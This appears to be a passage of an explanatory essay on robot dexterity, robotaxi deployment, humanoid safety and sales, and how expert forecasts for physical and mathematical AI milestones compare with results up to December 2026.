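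*Vision-only manipulation is hitting a wall* (Duchaine, 2026) argues that vision can guide a hand towards an object but cannot sense contact or slipping. Duchaine cites early laboratory work that used vibrations at the fingertips to predict failed grasps with 83 per cent accuracy and to detect slipping with 92 per cent. He was writing for Robotiq, which sells robot grippers and sensors, so he has an interest in the answer. His figures show that touch provides useful information, but a camera might have detected some of the same failures. Rodney Brooks has also argued that dexterity needs touch.

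Companies are trying both approaches. Physical Intelligence and Sunday Robotics rely on wrist cameras, while Figure's Helix 02 combines palm cameras with touch sensors. Holson said nobody yet knows whether cameras are enough. In the fifteen tasks, cameras were enough for much more than he expected, at least some of the time.

### Half the attempts failed

A medal required only one good video. A robot that succeeds 52 per cent of the time will almost certainly produce one if its owners let it try five times:

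1 − 0.48⁵ = 0.97

The contest therefore tested whether a robot could do a task at all. The videos alone would not have shown how often it failed, which we know only because Physical Intelligence published its average.

The setting also helped Physical Intelligence. Several of its robots were fixed in place, although Holson had meant the tasks for robots that could move around. The company did not expect a mobile base to make these tasks harder. That may be optimistic, since a robot that parks in a slightly different place each time sees and reaches everything from a slightly different angle, but the company did repeat the key task on a mobile robot. In that task, the robot picked the key up from a table instead of receiving it in its hand. Some readers of Holson's blog complained that the cleaning robot waved a sponge around without getting things very clean.

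The company achieved the 52 per cent success rate without the reinforcement learning that had roughly halved failures on some of its other hard tasks. A similar improvement would have raised the rate to 76 per cent. By April 2026 Generalist's robots were far more reliable than this on simpler tasks, and Generalist said they could also improvise when something disturbed them, according to Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026).

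Recovering from mistakes may matter more than skill with the hands. Jonathan Roberts, a roboticist at Queensland University of Technology, thinks the hardest part of a chore for a robot is noticing that something has gone wrong and working out what to do next, such as changing its grip when a plate slips. He says that sending people to the Moon is more straightforward than building a humanoid that can reliably load and unload a dishwasher. His comparison depends on the word "reliably", because Figure has already shown Helix 02 carrying out 61 actions in a row, over four minutes, without human control.

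Holson worried most about changes of scene. He told Scientific American that a policy might fail on a different table, in different light or with a different sock, and that each step towards wider use seemed to take about ten times as much data. Recording would then take weeks or months instead of days.

Even so, he now says home robots are at least six years away, down from at least 15, because he had expected even a demonstration of useful work in a human space to take much longer. He also warned that turning a laboratory video into a product takes a long time, pointing out that Waymo had cars driving on roads in 2009 but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024.

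### Leftovers and a harder second set

When Holson set a second round in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, three tasks were still unclaimed: the self-closing push door, the dress shirt, and the orange peeled without a tool. He also left open the original version of the key task, in which the robot uses only one hand. Nobody seems to have tried the push door, since Physical Intelligence's robot had already managed the harder pull door.

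Peeling an orange was the next task to be completed. gmt8press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) reported that in April 2026 a robot from the Chinese company Robotera peeled one with its bare hands. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* gives the time as 1 minute 47 seconds, against 2 minutes 46 seconds for Physical Intelligence's robot, which used a metal tool. Robotera's robot also used a key in 49 seconds, just under the 49.5 needed to be 25 per cent faster than the earlier time of 66 seconds. It turned a sock inside out after training on 120 examples, whereas Physical Intelligence had used 176.

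Physical Intelligence had called the orange task impossible for its own gripper, and it may well have been right. But another company's robot did the task less than four months later, so the limit did not apply to robots in general.

The second round has fifteen more tasks. Several require speed, such as catching an egg thrown from at least three feet away, throwing a yo-yo, or hammering a nail until its head is flush with the wood. Others take many steps, such as frying an egg and sliding it onto a plate unbroken, or taking out the rubbish and wheeling the bin to the kerb. The robot has 46 minutes for the hardest bedroom task, putting on a duvet cover. Holson responded to the complaint about waving sponges by requiring that no trace of ketchup remain on the counter.

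He gave no dates this time. He wrote that one task, turning to page 67 of a paperback while holding it, might not be very difficult, but added, "I also feel less confident in my guesses than I used to." He also dropped the rule that videos must run at normal speed, joking that robot companies were incapable of following it.

The new list also includes making a bed. Figure tested this repeatedly in unfamiliar homes, which is stronger evidence of a usable skill than a single medal-winning video would be.

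### Why were nails so hard?

Hammering was also an event at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing that August. Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026) contrasted the robots' record sprints with their struggles at practical tasks such as hammering.

*Humanoid robot games put real-world skills to the test* (闫, 2026) reports that 21 of the 51 events tested practical work. Robots moved luggage, restocked guest rooms and made beds in a mock hotel. In a mock restaurant, they had to set a microwave timer to five minutes and lost points if they were off by more than a minute. Autonomous robots kept their full score, while remotely controlled robots kept half.

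In the nail event, a robot held a hammer in its right hand and a nail in its left, and had five minutes to drive as many nails as it could into marked points on a soft board. Nails that went in at a slant did not count. In 央视新闻's *视频丨钉钉固定、拆箱拆包……机器人从“能走能跳”迈向“能干细活* (2026), a Chinese state television report, the chief referee said that the first blow was crucial and that many nails went in crooked.

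Nature Portfolio's *博尔特也拦不住这届机器人，但它们还不会钉钉子* (2026) describes how some robots missed the nail even when a team member in special gloves controlled every movement. Karen Liu, a computer scientist at Stanford, explained that a robot hand touches a tool over too small an area to apply much force. A sprint or a backflip is easier in this respect because the robot can follow a set path, with the torque needed at each millisecond known in advance.

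When a robot fails under human control, a poor policy can't be the whole explanation. The robot's hand may be too weak, or the operator may not be able to feel what the hand is doing. The latter was Holson's original point about force feedback, and it looks stronger for hammers than it did for peanut butter. A wrist camera also helps less with hammering, because a blow lasts a few thousandths of a second and often falls between two frames of video.

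Autonomous robots did better in some of the other events. 北京日报 reports that fully autonomous teams won four of the eight contests for dexterous hands: assembling with power tools, weighing powder, building with blocks and picking up beans with tweezers. The scoring makes these wins hard to interpret. A student steering a robot by remote control picked up 71 beans, up from 33 a week earlier, and her team came third. If the judges halved her count, an autonomous robot needed only 36 beans to beat her.

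The winners of the power-tool event had done poorly in the preliminary round because they had not allowed for the lighting in the hall. They collected more data and retrained their vision software, and in the final the robot could work even with the main lights off. Holson had warned about failures like the one in the preliminary round, though the team fixed it quickly for one task in one hall.

Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, described the same problem to 闫. He said that with enough data a model can succeed nearly every time in a controlled setting, but its performance can fall sharply when the object or the surroundings change. He expects a breakthrough within two to three years at the earliest and five to ten at the latest, by which he means a robot that can do about 80 per cent of everyday tasks in an unfamiliar place from simple spoken or written instructions.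 His forecast therefore has a deadline of 2036, but testing it would require agreement on which tasks count as everyday.

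## Which doubts about robot learning have held up?

Holson underestimated what a robot could do with cameras and pincers, but Rodney Brooks was more pessimistic. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks quoted all four of Holson's limits with approval and concluded that humanoid robots would not learn to use their hands well from the data that companies were collecting. Brooks has decades of experience, but he also has a commercial interest in the question, because he and Holson work at Robust.AI, which makes wheeled robots for warehouses. Later results have weakened his argument about touch. His doubts about safety near people and the speed of deployment have held up better, and so has the general worry about reliability.

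### Brooks's argument about touch

Brooks started from three famous successes of machine learning: turning speech into text, labelling images and generating language. People often call these end-to-end learning, meaning that a network learns every step from raw input to output. Brooks's first premise is that engineers had carefully prepared the input in each case.

- **Speech.** A typical program boosts the high frequencies that distinguish consonants, cuts the sound into pieces about 25 milliseconds long and measures the strength of each frequency band. Much of this comes from telephone engineers' work on which parts of a voice a listener needs.
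- **Images.** The program arranges the pixels in a grid, and the network applies the same detectors everywhere, so it recognises a cat in any corner of the picture. The design imitates what biologists found in the brains of cats and monkeys.
- **Language.** The program prepares text in the same way as a robot's written instructions, using about 50,000 kinds of words and word fragments for English and, in GPT-3, a list of 12,288 numbers for each.

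His second premise is that touch has no such tradition. People have ways to record, send and replay sounds and pictures, but not what a hand feels, so engineers don't know which parts of the signal a learning program needs.

The third premise is that human dexterity depends on touch. The hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 sensitive pressure receptors, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks described two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips have been numbed, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

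Brooks concluded that videos of people's hands, and teleoperation with little or no sense of force, provided the wrong data. He was thinking mainly of Figure and Tesla, which had both announced plans to train humanoids on video. He also thought that a policy mapping the latest sensor readings to the next action might be the wrong thing to learn, because people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He predicted that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

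### How much of the argument survived?

The first premise is historically accurate, but it is a weak objection to robots that learn from cameras, because they use the image grids and word fragments that engineers had already developed. Ma's experiments with human video fit the premise quite well, since the video helped far more when software had first located the hands.

The second premise is still mostly true. No collection of touch data is comparable to the huge collections of photographs and text, although Figure has put touch sensors in its robot's hands. Brooks praised one attempt to collect better data, a glove from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT. The glove holds a robot hand about 10 cm from the wearer's own hand, and sensors record what the robot's fingers touch as the wearer moves them.

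The argument is weakest where it moves from human hands to robot hands. The woman with numb fingertips did light the match, so touch made her faster and surer but wasn't essential. She had also learned the task before her fingertips were numb, whereas a robot can learn with other sensors from the beginning. A reader made this second point in a comment on Brooks's essay. Brooks replied that he had nothing against other sensors and was claiming only that ordinary colour cameras would not be enough. When another reader asked whether slow robots might still be useful, he answered that current approaches "won't be able to learn to do the tasks. Period."

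Physical Intelligence's robots provided a test of that claim three months later, because they had cameras but no force sensors. Brooks had picked out two of Holson's tasks as examples, hanging up a dress shirt and washing peanut butter off the robot's own hand. A robot has now washed its hand, but no one had claimed the shirt task when Holson set his second round. Figure's trial in 30 homes is a more direct test of learning from video, because it compared a model pretrained on people's recordings with one that wasn't, and the pretrained model did far better.

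These results refute the claim that cameras and human video cannot teach useful hand skills, but they don't show that a robot can match a human hand, which was the standard Brooks took from the humanoid companies' promises. His example was reaching into a bag's inner pocket and pulling out the right object by feel. A camera would be little help there, and folding towels and making beds don't test anything similar.

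Brooks still holds most of his doubts. Ten days after Physical Intelligence announced its results, he wrote in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) that he was still confident companies were collecting the wrong data and learning the wrong thing, at least for the next ten years. He was less sure of a further argument, that learning might not be the right approach at all. His formal prediction is that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, though he added that it might improve markedly. This will be hard to score without a measure of "pathetic".

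Some of Brooks's other forecasts are easier to check. In mid-2026, he repeated in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that dexterous hands would become generally available between 2030 and 2040. He also forecast that no one would sell a robot that could get around almost any American home before 2030. He complained that no laboratory had demonstrated one, and that the "homes" in humanoid videos were film sets with wide, clear walkways. Figure's trial in September answers the complaint about film sets. But Figure counted completed chores, so the result gives little evidence of how well its robots handle steps and narrow gaps between furniture.

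### Why 99 per cent is not enough

The doubt about reliability rests partly on arithmetic. Suppose a job has 100 steps, the robot gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, and any mistake ruins the job. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of finishing is

0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37

A robot that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time would complete a sequence of 61 actions, like the one Figure showed with Helix 02, only 54 per cent of the time. To finish 99 per cent of 100-step jobs, it could get only about one step in 10,000 wrong.

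Recovering from mistakes helps a lot. If the robot notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, only one step in 1,000 goes wrong for good, and it finishes 90 per cent of the jobs. Roberts's doubts about whether a robot can notice a slipping plate matter so much because a robot can't repair a mistake it doesn't notice.

Showing that a robot is reliable takes a lot of testing. A robot that fails once in 1,000 attempts will often complete a few hundred without a failure. The chance that it completes 3,000 is

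0.999³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

A company needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that a robot's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The number of trials needed is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate. For a four-minute chore, that means 200 hours of work without a failure, and a single failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 trials. Even if Figure's pretrained model had succeeded in all 420 of its attempts, that would have shown only that its failure rate was below about 0.7 per cent.

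The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the robot's later work, so three thousand successes in one kitchen are weak evidence of how the robot will perform in a different one.

### Why were driverless cars so late?

Driving is the best-known case in which the optimists were wrong, partly because of early demonstrations. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk that showed a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich. Twenty years later, DARPA's Urban Challenge made the idea look practical. In 2009 Google started the project that became Waymo, and in 2012 Brooks rode in one of its cars on a Californian highway.

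Executives then began to promise dates for self-driving cars. Brooks keeps a list of twenty such predictions from around 2017. Eighteen had deadlines up to the end of 2025, and by his count none of those has come true yet. His standard is strict because he doesn't count a car as self-driving if it can get help from a remote person. A more lenient judge might count some of the predictions as correct, since Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

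Elon Musk predicted in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis, or driverless taxis, on the road the following year. Brooks (2023), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, put the number at zero. Ford had expected to bring driverless technology to market in 2021, but it and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo, after spending $3.6 billion. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise was losing $5 million a day while running about 32 cars in San Francisco. One of its cars later dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. General Motors suspended the service in late 2023 and shut Cruise down a year later.

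Making the whole system cope with unusual situations held these companies back more than learning did. Neural networks had taken over image labelling in 2012, and that success probably encouraged the promises. Waymo's cars use neural networks to recognise objects and predict what other road users will do, along with laser scanners, radar and detailed maps. Tesla relies mainly on cameras and, since 2024, on a network that turns their images into driving commands.

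Brooks met one of these situations outside his house in November 2025. A delivery driver was unloading a nine-foot load that stuck out past the side of his truck, and an empty Waymo tried to squeeze through the gap. Brooks stood in its way. The car backed off, then tried twice more before turning around, apparently with a remote worker's help. Brooks thought a human driver would have understood at once and gone another way.

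### Robotaxis in late 2026

Waymo's service has grown well beyond a demonstration. By September 2026 the public could use it in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) used the state regulator's data to count 1.53 million rides in California that month, about 51,000 a day. The fleet has roughly 4,000 cars, and Waymo reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, citing the news site Semafor). Tesla is far behind, with about 3.3 million miles driven without a supervisor by October.

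Brooks's forecasts for driving were much better than the executives', but he was sometimes too pessimistic. In 2018 he predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 he acknowledged that San Francisco had something that looked and felt like one, though he did not fully count it because it used remote staff and was restrictive about where it stopped. In mid-2026 he expected Waymo to reach ten major cities by the end of the year, and it passed ten by September. His prediction that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028 still looks likely to hold.

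Waymo's safety record is good. The company reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured anyone than it estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95 per cent fewer that caused serious injury or death (about three instead of 58). By the shortcut above, a fleet with no serious crashes would need about 14 million miles to show that it was safer than human drivers on this measure, so Waymo has driven more than enough.

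The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, found a smaller but still large advantage over a wider range of crashes. Its independent study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer of the crashes that people would normally report to the police. The rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The institute could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their driverless mileage. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's record comes from city roads the company had already mapped.

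The case for Waymo's safety rests on crash statistics, much as the panel at the 2016 robotics workshop had expected. Its cars have driven far enough for researchers to measure how often they crash, but nobody has proved that they will behave correctly in every situation.

Remote staff still help the cars. Hubbard counted 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California between July and September, about four per 100 rides, or one every 200 miles. In January, Brooks had passed on a belief that remote staff stepped in every few miles. They seem to step in far less often than that, though Hubbard's count may leave out help given to moving cars.

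Even rare requests for help can cause trouble if they all come at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars asked staff to confirm what to do at some of the dark traffic lights. The staff could not keep up, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 for small jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open. In May 2026 it stopped driving on freeways after several safety incidents and did not resume until the end of July.

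### How long is the deployment lag?

The deployment lag is the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its routine, reliable use. For driverless taxis, it is 33 years if measured from the 1987 talk to the Phoenix service, but only ten if measured from Brooks's ride in 2012 to Waymo's expansion to San Francisco in 2022. Anyone who uses driving to predict how soon household robots will arrive has to decide whether a robot folding a towel is more comparable to the driverless cars of 1987 or those of 2012.

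Brooks thinks deployment at scale normally takes decades, especially for hardware. He says getting a machine to work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, he gives an example from his own research. He contributed an idea 40 years ago to a field now important for drones and mobile robots, and it took 30 years to start becoming practical. When a reader suggested that AI was shortening such cycles, he replied that people had made the same "this time is different" mistake in all his examples.

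But he chose the examples, and he has also described a counterexample. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times by the start of 2026, growth he admits he did not foresee. SpaceX already had a working rocket and was its own customer for about half the launches. Robots that still fail at a large share of their chores are in a weaker position.

### What are companies doing with humanoids?

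Sales of humanoid robots have grown very quickly, though analysts disagree about the numbers. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives three counts for the first half of 2026, and *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports a fourth, from the research firm IDC.

| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
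| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | More than 22,000 |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance (China) | More than 30,000, from Chinese makers alone |

Even IDC's figures for China differ. Koetsier's headline gives the country 95 per cent of the market, but TechNode's title is *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). One figure may count robots from Chinese makers, while the other counts robots delivered in China. Counterpoint has since counted more than 16,000 robots in the third quarter, bringing its nine-month total to over 38,000, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026).

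Counterpoint found that shops, theme parks and public venues accounted for most of the recent growth. Factories are buying some too, a trend Yu (2026) reported in August in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*. But shipment figures don't show how the robots are used. A shipped robot may greet visitors, sit in a laboratory or work a full shift, and the first two need little of the dexterity that Brooks was writing about.

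Hours of work would be a better measure. Brooks's former company, Rethink Robotics, sold factories thousands of robots that had arms but no legs. One in Oregon had worked for 35,236 hours, or about four years without a break, when its owners shut it down in late 2025. At about the same time, several heads of companies that make humanoid robots told the Wall Street Journal that their machines were mostly not yet useful for industrial or domestic work. Pras Velagapudi of Agility Robotics, which makes a two-legged warehouse robot called Digit, said his company had been trying to work out how to make a humanoid "that does useful work".

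Most robots that handle goods in factories and warehouses use pincers or suction cups, which are simpler than jointed fingers. Brooks says nobody has yet built jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial use.

There is little data on how often people have to help humanoids at work, and little that compares with California's data on taxis. Brooks wrote in January that companies' plans for robots in customers' homes all involved a remote operator. He also pointed out that small food delivery robots need at least three people for each delivery: one to load the robot, the customer to unload it, and a remote operator who can take over if something goes wrong. A robot can therefore complete every delivery and still save less labour than it appears to.

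### Three metres away

Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size humanoid robot when it is walking. The robot balances by using powerful motors to move stiff, heavy legs, which can hit someone hard if it falls.

Small humanoids feel safe to stand beside, but the danger rises steeply with size. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, has 2³ = 8 times the mass, and Brooks estimates that its movements carry at least eight times as much energy. A fall releases 16 times as much energy, because the robot's weight also drops twice as far.

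An emergency stop button doesn't solve the problem. Industrial robots have a red button that cuts the power to the motors, but a balancing robot may fall over when it loses power. Rethink's arms had a circuit that used the motors as brakes when the power went off, so the arms came down slowly. Brooks thinks something similar may be possible for humanoids, but engineers would still have to invent it.

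For now, companies can keep the robot in a work cell, an area separated from people. A commenter who appeared to speak for Agility Robotics told Brooks in 2025 that this was normal practice throughout robotics. The commenter called 24 months (late 2027) a conservative estimate for when a humanoid could safely leave its cell in an industrial setting, but Brooks doubted it would happen that soon.

Several makers have switched to lighter robots, which do less damage when they fall but can't carry much or support a person's weight. That rules them out for much of elderly care, one of the main reasons companies give for building humanoids. In 2018 Brooks predicted that before 2028 nobody would deploy a robot that could physically help an elderly person with several tasks, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet. By mid-2026 he had not seen a robot dependably help with any of them.

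## How did forecasts for physical tasks compare with forecasts for other fields?

Brooks, Holson and the car executives each chose what to predict, so their records can't show whether robots are harder to forecast than other uses of AI. A 2016 survey allows a fairer comparison because the same group gave dates for both physical and intellectual tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the answers of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. At least 24 people gave dates for each of the 32 tasks, or milestones, only three of which needed a robot.

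### From laundry to theorems

The table gives those three and the two mathematical tasks.

| Task | Wording in 2016 | People asked | Median wait, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry | Fold clothes "as well and as fast" as the median employee of a clothing shop | 30 | 5.6 |
| LEGO | "Physically assemble any LEGO set given the pieces and instructions", with robot hardware not specialised for the job | 35 | 8.4 |
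| 5 km race | "Beat the fastest human runners in a 5 kilometer race through city streets", with a two-legged robot | 28 | 11.8 |
| Putnam contest | "Perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition", a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 45 | 33.8 |
| Publishable mathematics | "Routinely and autonomously prove mathematical theorems that are publishable in top mathematics journals today", and also come up with the theorems | 31 | 43.4 |

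The researchers expected a robot to match a shop assistant at folding clothes about 38 years before a machine could do a research mathematician's job. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could manage it within a year if it chose to.

Katja Grace's team asked the same questions again in 2022 and 2023. In June 2023, *Through a Glass Darkly*, by the writer Scott Alexander, compared the first two rounds with what had happened since. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers, and lists six tasks that would probably take more than ten years. The six include publishable mathematics but none of the other four tasks in the table, so those four were forecast for 2033 or earlier.

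| Task | 2016 survey, from the paper | 2016 survey, from Alexander | 2022 survey, from Alexander | 2023 survey | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry | 2022 | 2021–22 | 2027 | By 2033 | Accurate folding; a shop assistant's speed not shown |
| LEGO | 2024 | 2026 | 2027 | By 2033 | Apparently not reached |
| 5 km race | 2028 | 2026 | 2032 | By 2033 | Winning pace reached in April 2026 |
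| Putnam contest | 2050 | 2051 | 2027 | By 2033 | Reached in 2025 |
| Publishable mathematics | 2059 | 2066 | 2037 | 2045 | Proofs reached in 2026; choosing the theorems less clear |

Alexander's years differ from the paper's because he summarised the answers differently. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for a task to have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace's team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves and found where the average crossed 50 per cent. Alexander's years match the median of the first group's answers. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, a blog post from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, lists those medians, and 15 of the 32 are exactly ten years, apparently because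 people like round numbers.

Whether the forecast for running was accurate depends on how the experts' answers are combined, since a success in spring 2026 is two years early by the paper's figure and on time by Alexander's. The experts also did not necessarily become more pessimistic about mathematics between 2022 and 2023, because the 2037 in the table is a plain median, while the 2045 comes from averaged curves.

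*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a smaller survey of researchers from 2019. The median answers gave machines a 55 per cent chance of handling laundry within ten years and a 50 per cent chance of handling the Putnam mathematics contest within fifty years, or by 2069.

### What had happened by December 2026?

Robots have taken longer to master folding laundry than the 2016 forecast predicted. Robots from Sunday Robotics and Figure can fold garments and towels, but neither company's results show a robot keeping up with a shop assistant. A generous judge might say the task already meets the forecast's definition, which requires only that a well-funded laboratory could close the gap within a year. Even then, it would be more than four years late. No robot seems to have built whatever LEGO set it was given, although autonomous robots won a block-building contest in Beijing in August.

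Running needs a short calculation, because the best evidence comes from a longer race. Honor's Lightning robot ran the Beijing half marathon, which is 21.0975 km, in 50 minutes 26 seconds, or 3,026 seconds:

3,026 ÷ 21.0975 = 143.4 seconds per kilometre

143.4 × 5 = 717 seconds, or 11 minutes 57 seconds

The Ethiopian runner Berihu Aregawi set a road record of 12 minutes 49 seconds for 5 km in 2021. A robot running at Lightning's average pace would have beaten him by 52 seconds. A robot could probably hold that pace for 5 km, because robots have now beaten the human records at both 1,500 metres and the half marathon.

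Whether this meets a milestone set in city streets depends on how strictly one reads the milestone. The robots ran on a closed course that their teams had rehearsed, but human road races also take place on closed streets, and the wording does not require autonomy or the ability to cope with traffic. A strict judge could wait for an actual 5 km race against elite runners, but by the survey's own test of feasibility, the task was within reach by April 2026. The question could also be read as requiring a robot to weave through an ordinary city at that speed, and on that reading the milestone has not yet been met.

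The forecasts about mathematics were wrong by decades. In November 2025, DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam contest, in which the best student scored 90.

Research mathematics followed within a year. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with Anthropic's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The next day, the community around Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified the proof as correct.

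Alpöge guided the approach, so this was not fully autonomous. The invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, better matches the survey's wording. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), from Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal Anthropic model found the argument that settles it, and the company's researchers then confirmed it. "Routinely" also looks fair, since Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026) that about half of new mathematics papers now disclose contributions from AI. The requirement that the machine come up with its own theorems is the least certain to have been met, because people had posed these famous problems long before.

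The 2023 survey added the harder task of solving one of a list of long-standing mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, without further human input. The experts expected this to take 27 years. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of the Millennium Prize problems, came three years after the survey, but it does not meet the task's strict wording because Alpöge provided guidance.

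Errors measured in years exaggerate the contrast, since a forecast of 5.6 years can't be early by more than 5.6 years. Dividing the actual wait by the forecast wait is fairer:

| Task | Actual wait ÷ forecast wait |
|---|---|
| Laundry | More than 10.5 ÷ 5.6 = 1.9 |
| LEGO | More than 10.5 ÷ 8.4 = 1.25 |
| 5 km race | 9.9 ÷ 11.8 = 0.84 |
| Putnam contest | 9.5 ÷ 33.8 = 0.28 |
| Publishable mathematics | 10.4 ÷ 43.4 = 0.24 |

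By this measure, the forecast for running was good. Manual work has taken longer than expected, while mathematics took about a quarter of the expected time. The forecasts therefore don't support a general rule that physical tasks come late, because the results for running and manual work differed from each other as well as from those for mathematics.

### Did the experts at least get the order right?

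Forecasts can be useful even if every date is wrong, as long as they get the order of the tasks right. For the 2022 survey, Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order the experts expected and what AI had achieved, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean none. The experts had expected AI to beat the video game Angry Birds first, but it had still not done so.

Other forecasts from that survey were just as poor. Nine milestones arrived earlier than the median forecast and none arrived later. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving so early. Some had happened before the survey went out. For example, a program beat a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected that milestone in 2027.

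Alexander's explanation is that people give a number of years that sounds right, regardless of when they are asked. The forecasts for physical tasks fit this well. The median forecast for laundry was 5.5 years in 2016 and about five years in 2022, and for the 5 km race it was ten years both times. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) may have encouraged such answers, since its questionnaire was meant to take about 15 minutes and included the instruction to "just give us your current best guesses".

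The 2016 panel did better. Rethink Priorities' blog post scored its forecasts in February 2023 with the Brier score, the average of

(probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. When the post's author shuffled the forecasts at random among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31, so the experts' order did contain some information.

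In the same table, the median respondent had given eight of the 32 milestones at least even odds of being feasible by then. Four of those eight had happened, and the other four, which were three video game tasks and laundry, had not. Six of the 24 milestones with lower odds had also happened. The author concluded that AI had progressed faster than expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

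The two results are compatible because Alexander measured the 2022 forecasts less than a year after the survey, when AI had not yet done most of the tasks and nobody could know in what order it would do them.

The forecasts look much worse on the five tasks in the tables than on the full list. The five tasks form nine pairs, leaving out laundry and LEGO because neither is settled, and the 2016 forecasts put at most two of those pairs in the right order. But these are only five of the 32 tasks, and the result is striking partly because they include mathematics, the most extreme case on the list. Moravec's paradox would have ordered laundry and theorems better than the machine learning researchers did, but it would not have led anyone to expect record-breaking robot runners before a robot that folds laundry as fast as a shop assistant.

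### Newer forecasts about robots

Most expert surveys cover human-level AI in general, so it is hard to separate forecasts for physical tasks from forecasts for mental ones. Respondents in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they didn't give the same chance for every occupation until 2116. Grace and colleagues can't explain why the answers to two nearly identical questions differ so much, but they suggest that people may think of physical manipulation when they read "occupations" and not when they read "tasks". Of the six jobs in that survey that respondents expected to be slow to automate, the only physical one was wiring a new house, at 17 years.

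People who work on robots have not been much more pessimistic than other AI researchers. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list last updated in January 2024, includes a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh. Its 101 robotics experts gave a median date of 2065 for a 50% chance of human-level AI, while the 200 AI experts gave 2061 and the 548 non-experts gave 2039.

The largest current forecasting effort is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, with more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests). One of its monthly rounds covered robotics, but its headline question about artificial general intelligence leaves robots out. The definition covers only non-physical work, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert gives an 80 per cent chance that most of the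 panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert's middle estimate for the date is 2050, which is not a forecast for household robots.

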